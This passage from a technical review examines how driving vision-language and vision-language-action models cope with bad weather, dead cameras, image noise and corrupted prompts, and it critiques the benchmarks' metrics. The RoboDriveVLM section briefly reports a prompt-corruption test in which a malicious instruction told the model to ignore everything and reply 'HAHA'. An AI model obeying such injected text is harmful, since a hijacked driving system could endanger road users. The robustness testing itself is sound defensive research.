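| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7% | 28.1% | 21.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 78.3% | 32.6% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2% | 34.2% | 13.2% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7% | 39.3% | 19.1% |

An unchanged answer is an error only if the correct answer changed, but Gangisetty and colleagues treat a low rate of change as a sign that the model isn't using the image. Fog should change the answer to "Should the driver turn on the headlights?", while the answer to a question about whether there is a traffic light may well stay the same. Their measure counts every changed answer. The main text doesn't restrict it to pairs with different correct answers or give the number of such pairs, so the ideal rate is unknown. PaliGemma changed its answers most often, yet three other models were about 10 points more accurate.

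Rewording shouldn't change any answers, but it changed 13% to 22% of them, which gives a rough baseline. Five models changed their answers more often when the weather changed than when the wording did, so they were probably responding to the picture. Moondream did the opposite. The comparison is rough because the two rates come from different sets of images. InternVL3's overall rate of 27.9% is also lower than its separate rates for fog, rain and snow (30.9%, 31.5% and 28.8%), so it can't be an average of them.

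Moondream's other results also suggest that it makes little use of the weather. It was right on 76.0% of the questions whose correct answer was "yes" and 46.5% of those whose correct answer was "no". On clear days, when many precautions are unnecessary, its accuracy was 36.6%. SmolVLM did better on "no" questions (85.8%) than on "yes" questions (43.8%). It had the same overall accuracy as PaliGemma, which did almost equally well on both.

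All six models did better at night than on clear days. Gangisetty and colleagues suggest that the models exploited the fact that many precautions, such as using headlights, are right at night. This explanation fits Moondream, but SmolVLM also improved, from 69.4% to 79.6%. SmolVLM leans towards "no", so it should have done worse if most of the right answers were "yes".

They also ran a blank-image test on every question. The main text reports that the models did well without images, often giving confident driving advice and sometimes refusing to answer. This agrees with DriveBench, but the main text gives no accuracy figures for the test, so readers cannot calculate how much the images helped. The accuracy scores also leave out unclear replies. This avoids counting a refusal as an error, but a model that refused most questions could still score highly on the rest.

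### Real bad weather

Adding artificial fog to an image isolates the effect of the fog, because the rest of the scene stays the same, but the result may not look much like a real drive in fog. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings from K-Radar, a public dataset of drives that include real fog, rain, sleet and snow. It has over 13,000 multiple-choice questions about 1,300 moments from these drives. For each moment, the model gets a camera image and two pictures of the scene from above, one made from radar data and one from LiDAR, a laser scanner.

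They tested GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13 open models, and trained a model of their own, ObsDrive, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The "visibility" questions ask how well each sensor can observe an object and whether the sensors agree. Some of the results, in percent correct:

| Model | Visibility | Spatial relations | Finding the risk | Judging a path's safety | Choosing a cautious action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
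| GPT-5 | 41.9 | 61.0 | 53.3 | 54.5 | 92.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.7 | 88.0 | 68.3 | 72.3 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 41.4 | 67.1 | 60.1 | 79.2 | 99.8 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 14.3 | 32.6 | 56.8 | 42.5 | 99.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.7 | 48.9 | 55.1 | 52.2 | 94.7 |
| ObsDrive | 65.3 | 83.9 | 61.3 | 99.0 | 99.4 |

Alpamayo got 14% of the visibility questions right but chose the cautious action 99.6% of the time, so its caution can hardly have come from a good estimate of what it could see. If the cautious option is nearly always correct, a model could score this well by always choosing it, without using any of the images. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models don't understand what is risky but do know they should be cautious, and even the second claim may be too generous.

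The paper also reports that most models judge visibility best in normal weather, but its figures don't support this. On questions about a single sensor, GPT-5 scored 39.6% in normal weather, 37.8% in fog and 53.6% in sleet. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 56.2% in normal weather and 57.4% in fog. The paper gives scores by weather for 11 existing models, but Perception-R1's five scores are identical to Alpamayo's, which looks like a copying error. Of the other ten models, only three did best in normal weather. Each kind of weather also comes with different scenes and correct answers, so these scores can't isolate the effect of the weather.

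Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead should also be treated with some caution, because Yan and colleagues used the model to refine the visibility labels and the questions. People then checked every question, however, and InternVL3-38B, which was used to help write the first drafts, scored only 47.4% on spatial relations, so a model's use in this process didn't guarantee it a high score. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, is the newest proprietary model named in these studies and is already well behind the strongest models of December 2026.

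Models also recognize the weather in dashcam video better than they understand the traffic. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Traffic Scene Understanding in Inclement Winter Weather* (Awad, Kosireddy and colleagues, 2026) tested open and proprietary models on 509 clips, some with snow and some with hazardous events. The models detected winter weather with 97% to 99% accuracy and accidents with 51% to 79%. The 2025 competition built on DriveBench had a similar result.

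### Answers hidden in the text

A high score in bad conditions can also come from text that contains the answer. Yu, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts*, took fourth place in that competition and report 96% accuracy under severe corruption. This can't be their overall accuracy in the second phase, which was 67.4%. Their prompt in that phase included a list of objects from the nuScenes annotations, with each object's distance and whether it was moving or stopped. A model with that list can answer many of the questions without a clear image.

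Training raised ObsDrive's score for judging a path's safety from 52.2% to 99.0%, well above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 72.3%, but raised its accuracy on DriveBench by only 0.1 to 2.4 points. This difference makes the safety score suspicious. ObsDrive may have learned to judge paths, or it may have learned a subtle pattern in how the safety test describes unsafe ones. Testing the trained model with blank images would help to settle this.

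*Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving* (Kulgod, Ye and colleagues, 2026), from the robotaxi company Zoox, found that a model trained on the company's own data could often answer questions about a video without seeing it. In the test, a model is given a ten-second clip of traffic from above and chooses which of four maneuvers a vehicle made. Gemini 2.5 wrote both the right answers and the wrong options. After training on these questions, Qwen2-VL-2B got 93.8% right with the video. With the video blanked out, it still got 91.9% right on questions that didn't offer "agent not visible" as an option, compared with 25% for guessing.

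Inspecting a sample of the questions revealed no obvious clues to the answers. Without the video, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 38.1% right and an untrained Qwen2-VL-7B got 29.6%, so a blank-image test with ordinary models would have missed most of the problem. DriveLM-Agent also learned to answer DriveLM's questions without the images.

Kulgod and colleagues replaced the wrong options with right answers to questions about other clips, so an option's style no longer revealed whether it was right. Accuracy without the video fell from 66.9 points above guessing to 2.9. With the video, the model got 75.7% right. That rose to 92.1% when they also trained the part of the model that processes images and left the options out of some questions early in training. They tested only one small model on one task, but the results show that the model could learn to use the video once it could no longer rely on the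 style of the options.

The repaired training also changed how the model responded to a blank video. The model was right every time when "agent not visible" was the correct answer, but only 0.2% of the time when that option was offered but wrong. It had evidently learned to choose "agent not visible" whenever it was offered. That is the sensible answer for a blank video, but DriveBench's three options didn't include it.

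## What happens when a camera view is missing?

Fog, glare and blur degrade a camera's images but usually leave some usable information. When a camera fails, the car loses its whole view in one direction, while the other cameras still produce sharp images. A model can then describe most of the scene accurately and still miss a vehicle the car needs to respond to.

### Six views of one scene

DriveBench's images come from cars with six cameras, which face front, front left, front right, back, back left and back right. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) reports that together they cover the full circle around the car. The cars also carried five radars and a LiDAR, but DriveBench gives its models only camera images. Neighboring views overlap at the edges, so when one camera fails, an object near the border of its view may still be visible in the next view, but an object in the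 middle is not.

Suppose a car is about to move into the left lane while a motorcycle, visible only to the back-left camera, comes up fast in that lane. If that camera's image is blurred, a headlight or a dark shape may still be visible. If the camera is dead, the front-left camera may still show an empty lane, making "the lane is clear" a plausible wrong answer. The safe answer is that the available images aren't enough to tell, so the car should stay in its lane. To give that answer, the model has to identify that the question depends on the back-left camera and detect that its image is missing.

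### Camera Crash and Frame Lost

Two of DriveBench's 15 corruptions replace whole images with black frames. In Camera Crash, Xie and colleagues black out the images from particular cameras, as if those cameras had stopped working. In Frame Lost, they black out random frames to imitate a temporary transmission failure.

*RoboBEV* (2023), an earlier test of 3D object detectors, shows the difference more clearly. Under Camera Crash, the severity level is the number of cameras that stay off, from one to five. Under Frame Lost, each camera drops out at each frame with probability severity/6, so a detector that uses earlier frames can partly fill the gap. In one example where both faults removed the front-left image, such a detector still predicted objects there under Frame Lost, but none under Camera Crash. DriveBench gives its models images from a single moment by default, so they have no earlier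 frames to use.

These are the results on DriveBench's 200 multiple-choice perception questions. The last two columns show how many points accuracy changed when the question named the fault, which Xie and colleagues report for nine of the models:

| Model | Clean | Camera Crash | Frame Lost | Crash named | Loss named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 50.0% | 51.5% | −12.9 | −11.0 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% | 57.0% | −16.4 | −9.3 |
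| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 58.0% | 56.0% | −20.9 | −29.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | −2.8 | −9.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| Dolphins | 7.0% | 5.5% | 7.5% | – | – |
| DriveLM-Agent | 40.0% | 39.5% | 29.5% | – | – |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 31.0% | 26.5% | −6.1 | −18.3 |
| Oryx | 51.0% | 32.5% | 29.0% | – | – |
| InternVL2-8B | 56.5% | 50.5% | 31.0% | −17.5 | −0.2 |
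| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 39.0% | 29.5% | +7.2 | +11.0 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 32.5% | 23.5% | +3.0 | +8.3 |

These figures are weak evidence about the lane-change problem, because Xie and colleagues gave the model only one picture when a question concerned only one camera. The model then got either an untouched picture or a black one, and never had to spot a black view among five good ones. The two settings are therefore largely a blank-image test in which only some of the pictures are black. The results for Qwen2-VL-72B and Phi-3 fit this reading well. Under Camera Crash, they lost 58% and 59% as many points as they lost with no image at all, and under Frame Lost both lost 84% as many. GPT-4o's results don't fit and are hard to explain, since it lost 9 points under Camera Crash and none when every picture was black.

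People got 80% right under Camera Crash and 40% under Frame Lost, compared with 93.3% on clean images. They saw only 15 keyframes, so these figures are rough.

Naming the fault lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's score the most. As with the other corruptions, the model may have lost points by refusing to answer, which would be sensible when the image is black. Qwen2-VL-72B and Phi-3 gained points, perhaps because the hint led them to guess where they had previously declined to answer.

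On open-ended planning questions, which another language model grades, GPT-4o scored 84.1 out of 100 under Camera Crash, compared with 75.8 on clean images. The Camera Crash score was its highest for planning in any of the 17 settings. This probably reflects weaknesses in the grading model, because losing images shouldn't improve a plan. In a published Frame Lost example, Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4o listed visible objects, while LLaVA-NeXT and DriveLM-Agent tended to include some that weren't there.

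### Planning with only the front camera

A more direct test is to remove every view except the front one. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?* with MVDriveBench, a benchmark of 4,303 questions about 2,418 videos from an NVIDIA driving dataset. Each video shows six synchronized views in a grid, and the questions cover 12 tasks, from following an object between cameras to choosing what the car should do.

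Liu and colleagues looked for scenes where the other cameras matter by showing a large Qwen3.5 model only the front view and keeping the clips where the model judged that view insufficient. A model then wrote the questions, and people removed faulty ones. Because the filter was applied to clips rather than questions, a clip that needs the rear camera can still be paired with a question that can be answered without it.

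GPT-5.5 scored highest of the 23 models, with 80.1, and people scored 88.5. Here are some of the scores with all six cameras and with only the front one:

| | Overall, six | Overall, front | Planning, six | Planning, front | Motion, six | Motion, front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.5 | – | 95.9 | – | 86.7 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 78.8 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 68.9 | 67.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.3 | 78.4 | 93.9 | 100.0 | 66.1 | 65.2 |
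| GPT-4o | 74.3 | 65.1 | 97.0 | 98.1 | 54.1 | 45.0 |
| InternVL3-78B | 71.2 | 55.6 | 97.2 | 97.0 | 59.0 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.4 | 52.4 | 97.8 | 98.3 | 52.4 | 32.4 |
| ReCogDrive-VLM-8B | 47.3 | 44.4 | 97.8 | 94.2 | 28.8 | 27.3 |
| Cosmos-Reason1-7B | 45.7 | 44.1 | 98.6 | 97.0 | 28.1 | 25.6 |

The large open models used the other cameras for some tasks. Without them, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score fell from 42.3 to 15.1 for tracking objects and from 61.3 to 23.2 for identifying the key object, but its planning score rose by half a point. Ten of the 23 models scored above 95 on planning with only the front camera.

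The five models that Liu and colleagues class as specialists, built for driving or robotics, show the same split with all six cameras, scoring between 94.5 and 98.6 on planning and between 28.1 and 34.0 on understanding motion. A model that can rarely tell how surrounding vehicles are moving can't be basing near-perfect plans on their movements. Liu and colleagues conclude that such models rely on general driving habits, such as slowing down because it is usually safe.

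The planning questions are part of the problem. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking scored 29.0 on planning with six cameras and 85.9 with one. Removing five cameras can't have made it better at planning, so the score probably changed because the model's answers shifted toward a different option. For these questions, the front-view test mainly shows that a model can score high without seeing the whole scene.

A similar problem affects the questions about consistency between views. Qwen3-VL-30B, Qwen3.5-27B and MiMo-Embodied-7B all scored exactly 14.6 on them. This is unlikely to be chance, so the models may have given one constant answer, as LLaVA-1.5 did in DriveBench. If most of these questions are yes-or-no, the opposite constant answer would score about 85. That would make GPT-4o's 89.4 much less impressive, although its fall to 42.7 with the front camera alone shows that the missing views changed its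 answers. GPT-5.5's score barely changed, from 76.7 to 76.5, on questions that were supposed to need several cameras.

GPT-5.5's overall loss of 1.3 points could therefore mean either that it guesses well or that the front view is usually enough. Testing people with only the front camera or asking the models the same questions with a blank video would have helped to separate these explanations.

Liu and colleagues also ran the specialist models in AlpaSim, a simulator that redraws the camera views as the car moves. Models that scored higher on the questions generally drove more safely, but this comparison covers only a handful of models and leaves out Alpamayo-R1-10B, which didn't follow the pattern.

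### Right answer, wrong camera

Another approach keeps all six views and asks the model which one supports its answer. *Where Does the Answer Come From?* (Wang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses 122 questions written about possible conflicts in nuScenes scenes, such as why a situation is risky or what a pedestrian will probably do next. Software proposed the camera with the best evidence for each question, and people checked its choices. For the few questions with no supporting view, the correct choice was "none".

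They ran three tests. In the first, the model saw all six views and picked a camera. In the second, it saw only the correct view and answered the question. In the third, it had to pick the camera and answer in one go. The results, with multiple-choice answers:

| Model | Picked the right camera | Answered correctly, given the right view | Both right in one go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.6% | 89.3% | 73.2% |
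| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 86.9% | 66.9% |
| Gemini | 74.1% | 89.3% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.6% | 66.4% | 43.5% |
| InternVL3 | 61.5% | 82.0% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.6% | 78.7% | 8.4% |

Wang and colleagues don't name the versions of Claude and Gemini.

The camera scores overstate how well the models pick the right camera. The breakdown by region implies that a front view was correct for 88 of the 122 questions. If that means the front camera alone, a program that always picked it would score 72%, just below Gemini and above all three open models. On the 26 questions about side views, the ones that matter for a lane change, Claude picked the right camera 46% of the time, GPT-5.4 54% and Gemini 58%. Only two questions depended on the rear view.

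The six models gave 732 multiple-choice answers, of which 601 were correct, but for 192 of those 601 (32%) the model had picked the wrong camera. Qwen2.5-VL-7B accounts for 86 of the 192. It never picked the front camera when that was the right choice, so it may have had trouble with the task format. Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini together picked the wrong camera for 48 of their 324 correct answers (15%).

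Wang and colleagues treat these cases as correct answers based on the wrong evidence, but the count combines two separate tests. In the first, the model chose a camera. In the second, it answered the question after seeing only the correct view. A model could fail to find the motorcycle among six pictures and then describe it correctly when shown the right one. That is a serious weakness in a car, but it isn't the same as guessing the answer. The third test, in which the model gives the camera and the answer together, could have settled the matter, but the published breakdown doesn't use it.

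Claude's choice of camera gives some indication of whether it will answer correctly. In the second test, it answered 97 of 100 questions correctly when it had picked the right camera, compared with 12 of 22 when it had picked the wrong one. Part of this gap is probably because the same questions are hard in both tests.

The models almost never chose "none" when no camera supported the question. Claude and Qwen2.5-VL-7B each did so once in what appear to be six cases, and the other four models never did. Of these tests, this one is the closest to the case of the dead back-left camera. A better test would black out the camera that Wang and colleagues marked as correct, leave the other five on, and count how often the model declines to answer.

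### How an occupancy network loses its view

An occupancy network maps the space around the car by dividing it into small blocks and predicting what, if anything, fills each one. It has no language interface, and its errors are easier to interpret because a missing camera should leave a hole in the map.

The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume that is both predicted and truly filled, divided by the volume that is either. A perfect map scores 100%. Lin, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *M²-Occ*, measured it for SurroundOcc, an existing network that uses the six nuScenes cameras, and for a version that reconstructs the missing views:

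| Cameras missing | SurroundOcc | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.18% | – |
| 1 | 27.70% | 29.77% |
| 3 | 20.00% | 26.20% |
| 5 | 13.57% | 20.24% |

SurroundOcc gets steadily worse as it loses cameras, and its performance also depends on which camera is missing. Its score is 23.51% without the rear camera and 29.83% without the front-left one.

The reconstruction uses the overlap between neighboring cameras to predict the missing view's features, the numerical descriptions that the network computes from each image, rather than the picture itself. The network takes the features from the edges of the two neighboring views, where they overlap the lost one, puts a learned placeholder between them, and predicts the features for the whole view. During training, Lin and colleagues hide views at random and penalize the squared difference between the predicted and real features. A second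 component adjusts the result towards stored examples of what cars, roads and other classes typically look like, but with one camera missing it adds only 0.07 points of IoU.

With the rear camera missing, reconstruction raised the overall score from 23.51% to 27.87% and the road surface score from 28.11% to 34.24%. But scores fell for pedestrians, from 8.68% to 5.96%, and for traffic cones, from 7.40% to 5.47%. Lin and colleagues explain that the overlapping strips may show too little of small or distant objects and that the reconstruction loses fine detail. Adding the same method to another network, TPVFormer, raised its pedestrian scores, but it raised them almost as much when all six cameras were working, so better training may explain most of that gain.

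In the lane-change example, this method could fill the dark area behind the car with a convincing stretch of road and leave out the motorcycle. The planner would need a record of which parts of the map the network had reconstructed. Reconstruction also increases processing time, from 0.50 seconds per scene with the original network to 0.77 seconds with one view to reconstruct and 1.25 seconds with five.

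## Does a degraded image change the planned path?

Most of the tests so far score a model's answers, but a wrong answer about a motorcycle does harm only if the car also takes a wrong path. A VLA outputs that path as a list of waypoints, the positions the car should reach at fixed moments over the next few seconds, so researchers can degrade the image and measure how far the waypoints move. Some VLAs also write a reason for the path.

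### Noise, fog and Alpamayo R1

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, tested Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter VLA. Both work at NVIDIA, which built the model. Its successor, Alpamayo-1.5, is the model other researchers tested on question answering. Alpamayo R1 receives several camera views and the car's recent motion. It plans 64 waypoints, one every tenth of a second, and writes an explanation such as "Slow down because the lead vehicle is braking ahead".

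The usual measure of a planned path is average displacement error (ADE):

ADE = (1/T) · Σ ‖p̂_t − p_t‖

Here p̂_t is the planned position at waypoint t, p_t is the car's position in the recording, and T is the number of waypoints. The distance can be sideways or along the road, so a plan that brakes earlier than the human driver also has an error.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj ran the model on 1,996 recorded scenarios, both with clean images and under eight perturbations. In the table, σ is the strength of the random noise added to each pixel. The last column compares each plan with the one the model made from the clean image.

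| Images | ADE | Explanations changed | Deviation above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.00 m | – | – |
| Noise, σ = 10 | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Brightened | 2.06 m | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Darkened | 2.06 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 2.07 m | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Noise, σ = 50 | 2.16 m | 45.4% | 61.0% |
| Noise, σ = 70 | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |

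A program that continues straight ahead at the current speed has an ADE of 6.32 m, so the model kept most of its advantage over that program even under the heaviest noise. A run with blank images would show how much of that advantage comes from the cameras and how much from the car's recent motion.

The smaller differences in ADE are unreliable. In a later experiment with the same settings, the ADE at σ = 30 was 1.97 m, 0.1 m lower than in the main run and slightly lower than with clean images.

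### How large is a deviation of 21.8?

When the explanation changed, the plan deviated from the clean plan by 21.8 on average, compared with 4.1 when the explanation stayed the same. Priyadershi and Frtunikj give these figures in metres and describe a deviation above 5 m as enough to cross several lanes at highway speed. But they define the deviation as a norm over the whole trajectory, which means squaring the distance d_t between the two plans at each waypoint, adding up the squares and taking the square root:

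D = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²)

The deviation grows with the number of waypoints. For 64 waypoints, dividing it by √64 = 8 gives the root-mean-square distance per waypoint, which is about 2.7 m for a deviation of 21.8, 0.5 m for 4.1 and 0.6 m for the threshold of 5. If the gap between the plans grows steadily from zero, a deviation of 21.8 means they end about 4.7 m apart.

The ADE figures confirm that 21.8 can't be an average distance, because the average distance between two plans is at most the sum of their ADEs. That sum is about 4.1 m across the eight perturbations, but the average deviation over all pairs is 10.2.

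A plan that deviates from the clean plan by 2.7 m per waypoint could still cause a crash, but it isn't necessarily 2.7 m off course. The clean plan was already 2 m from the human driver's recorded path on average, and corruption raised this average displacement error (ADE) by no more than 0.30 m. Many of the changed plans must therefore have been about as close to the driver's path as the originals.

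A few plans moved much further. In a follow-up, *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) sorted the cases with changed explanations into six bands by deviation. The top two bands, with average deviations of 76 and 124 (9.5 and 15.5 m per waypoint), contain about 5% of these cases. At stop signals, 11.8% of the cases with changed explanations fell in these two bands, compared with 2.9% when the car was keeping its lane.

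The follow-up also proposes a noise limit for each kind of scenario, defined as the strongest noise at which ADE stays within 15% of its clean value. The limit is σ = 70 for stop signals and σ = 50 for lane keeping. The difference is partly because a 15% margin allows a larger increase in error where the model is already less accurate. ADE can rise by 0.37 m for stop signals, where the clean value is 2.47 m, but by only 0.20 m for lane keeping, where it is 1.31 m.

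### Changed explanations as a warning

Since changed explanations go together with changed paths, Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose using a changed explanation as an alarm. Across all the perturbations, the alarm caught 64.7% of deviations above 5 and went off in 10.2% of the other cases. It worked best under the mildest noise, where it caught 78.7% of these deviations with a false alarm rate of 4.1%. Under the heaviest noise, it caught 63.3% with a false alarm rate of 27.1%. About 85% of its alarms were right at that level, but an alarm that always went off would have been right 70.6% of the time, because that share of the plans exceeded the threshold.

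A car couldn't use this alarm as tested, because the alarm requires the explanation for a clean image of the same moment. If the car had that image, it could plan its path from it. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge this and suggest comparing explanations from consecutive frames, or training a small classifier to recognize suspicious explanations. Explanations also change between frames because traffic changes, so the first method would need a way to distinguish those changes from ones caused by image degradation.

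The alarm uses exact string matching, so a single different word sets it off. It is this strict because one word can reverse the meaning of a short explanation. *Lost in Fog* calls mere paraphrases negligible, because 98.9% of the changed explanations had a different action word or object. In a follow-up by the same researchers, however, 56% to 78% of the changes, depending on the action, were surface rewrites that kept the same action. How much of the text changed was also almost unrelated to how far the path moved (r = −0.03).

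Priyadershi and Frtunikj note that the link between text and path may not be causal, since both may depend on the same internal representation of the scene. Randomness could also contribute, because Alpamayo R1 picks its words partly at random. The researchers reset the random seed before each run to make the runs comparable, but a slightly different image can still change one word, and the rest of the explanation may then change too. If the model also uses random numbers to generate the path, a longer or shorter explanation could change which numbers it gets, and the path would move even if the model had interpreted the road correctly. This would fit the small rise in ADE and the finding that path deviations were as large with small edits to the explanation as with complete rewrites. Running the clean images again with another seed would show how much the explanations and paths vary without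 corruption.

### Do explanations or filters protect the path?

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also ran the model without explanations. Averaged over the clean images and the eight perturbations, ADE was 2.33 m without explanations and 2.06 m with them, a difference of 11.8%. They suppressed the explanations by limiting the output to one token, which they acknowledge changes more than the reasoning. A model that normally writes an explanation first may plan worse simply because its output is cut off.

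The explanations seem to help about as much with clean images as with noisy ones. ADE rose by 0.22 m from clean images to the heaviest noise both with and without explanations, although a line fitted through the noise levels is 15% flatter with them.

Six standard image filters, including blurring and JPEG compression, did little to reduce the average deviation. The best one lowered it by 0.7, from about 22, and no improvement was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. After filtering, deviations fell by 9.8 in cases that had started above 30 and rose by 7.9 in cases that had started below 10. The researchers suggest that smoothing harms images with mild damage, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, because cases picked for an extreme result tend to be less extreme on the next run.

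### When the text is damaged too

A VLA can also receive a damaged prompt. Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, corrupted both inputs in nuScenes scenes. They used six sensor corruptions (darkness, brightness, snow, fog, rain and motion blur) and five prompt corruptions (garbled letters, deleted words, driver commands, passengers' conversation and a malicious instruction). The table gives the average path error over three seconds, in metres:

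| Model | Clean | Dark | Fog | Garbled letters | Deleted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD (no language) | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | – | – |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.83 | 0.80 |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 1.92 |
| RoboDriveVLM, all sensors | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 1.35 |
| RoboDriveVLM, adapted | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

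Liao and colleagues built their own versions of DriveVLM and OpenEMMA, so their results may not apply to the originals. OpenEMMA's error rose from 0.95 m to between 1.06 and 1.10 m under all 11 corruptions. Corruptions as different as snow and missing words seem unlikely to have nearly the same effect, so the increase may have some other cause.

The metric used to score RoboDriveVLM adds a penalty for invalid outputs, which would otherwise drop out of the average. It multiplies the ratio of corrupted to clean error by (1 + the share of invalid outputs), but this penalty is too small. When a malicious prompt told the model to ignore everything and reply "HAHA", it gave 2,916 invalid outputs, about half the total, yet its penalized collision score was 100.95%, almost the same as with a clean prompt.

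As a remedy, Liao and colleagues added LiDAR and radar data as top-down images of the scene. This nearly removed the effect of fog, but under the strongest darkness the error still rose from 0.39 to 0.91 m, even though they had not corrupted the LiDAR data. The model apparently relied heavily on the cameras.

The model also adapts before the test, using 32 samples. For each one, it plans a path from the cameras alone, from LiDAR alone and from all the sensors, and then trains on the output to which it assigns the highest probability. This halved the error when words were deleted. But a car that drives into sudden fog has no time to adapt first, and a model can assign a high probability to a wrong output.

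### Newer VLAs differ widely

*GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared vision-language-action models on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans from 0 to 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Under fog, rain, snow and overexposure, AutoVLA's score fell by 19.0 points on average, from 89.5 on clean images, while Qwen-Drive's fell by 1.0, from 90.5.

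A small drop in score can again mean that a model ignores the camera. Fu and colleagues measured this with gray images. Their example is a version of NoRD trained only to imitate drivers, which lost 0.3 points under motion blur, compression and noise but scored only 76.6 on clean images.

Fu and colleagues trained a planner on blurred and darkened images as well as clean ones. This reduced its average loss under those two corruptions from 2.20 to 0.38 points without worsening its performance on clean images. The training also helped with motion blur, but hardly with compression or noise.

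### Hiding the one thing that matters

All of these tests degrade the whole image. Guo and Song (2026), in *Hidden Hazards*, instead placed a patch of simulated dirt either over a road user in the car's path or at the same height on the far side of the picture. They then checked whether the planned path would hit any nearby road user, using the positions in the recording. These are some of the results for AutoVLA in 688 nuScenes scenes:

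| Images | Plans that collide | Increase in path error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16.1% | – |
| Dirt over the road user | 20.9% | 0.08 m |
| Dirt elsewhere | 16.9% | 0.03 m |
| Strong glare over the road user, latest frame only | 16.6% | 0.08 m |
| Rain | 16.6% | 0.10 m |

Rain increased the path error more than the dirt did but hardly affected collisions. Path error is the average distance from the human driver's path, so it doesn't show whether a deviation is harmless or would hit a pedestrian. In the scenes where only the dirt caused a collision, 92% of the plans covered more distance than the clean plan, by 5.4 m on average.

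Qwen-Drive responded more sensibly by planning a path 1.1 m shorter, and its collision rate did not rise significantly. Fog raised the rate by 8.7 points from 2.4%, but on a separate set of 599 scenes the rate was 5.2% both with and without fog. In night recordings, hiding the road user raised Qwen-Drive's collision rate by 9 points even though the model slowed down.

Guo and Song propose filling the damaged area from the last clean image, or replacing the whole frame with it. On the separate set, this lowered AutoVLA's collision rate with a hidden road user from 25.6% to 21.5%, close to its 19.8% rate on clean images. The clean image is two seconds old, so it can show a pedestrian who was already visible but not a motorcycle that has arrived since.

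### Letting the model drive

All the tests of planned paths above are open-loop, meaning the model plans from a recording and its plan doesn't affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the plan and the simulator produces the view from its new position. A small error can then grow, because the car drifts into positions the human driver never reached, but the model may also be able to correct it.

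He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, tested one VLA, Impromptu-VLA with 3 billion parameters, in both ways. The open-loop test used nuScenes, and the closed-loop test used NeuroNCAP, a simulator that stages dangerous situations:

| Image | Open-loop error | Closed-loop safety score | Runs with a collision |
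|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.311 m | 1.555 | 76.6% |
| Resolution cut by 90% | 0.319 m | 1.066 | 85.0% |
| Replaced by random noise | 0.323 m | 1.471 | 73.7% |
| Blocks of the image shuffled | 0.325 m | 1.680 | 73.1% |
| Removed | 0.333 m | 1.328 | 79.3% |

The worst type of damage differs between the two tests. Cutting the resolution had the smallest effect on the open-loop error (+2.6%) and the largest on the safety score (−31.5%). Removing the image raised the error by 7.1% and lowered the score by 14.6%.

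In one scenario, the simulator placed a stationary vehicle in the car's path. The model slowed down when it had the image, but without it the car stayed close to the path in the original recording, where there had been no obstacle. That plan would have scored well in an open-loop test. The model's prompt includes the car's motion over the previous three seconds, which is often enough to predict the next three.

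He et al. conclude that closed-loop safety depends more on vision, but in their results this model gained little from its camera. It crashed in three quarters of the runs with clean images, and removing the image raised the crash rate by less than three percentage points. It scored higher with shuffled images than with clean ones, perhaps because it drove more cautiously.

Other planners show the same mismatch between the two kinds of test. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) reports that UniAD had an open-loop error of 0.73 m and a closed-loop driving score of 45.8, while TCP-traj had a larger error (1.70 m) but a better score (59.9). According to *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), training a planner without altered camera views barely affected its open-loop error but multiplied one class of driving infractions by 5.7.

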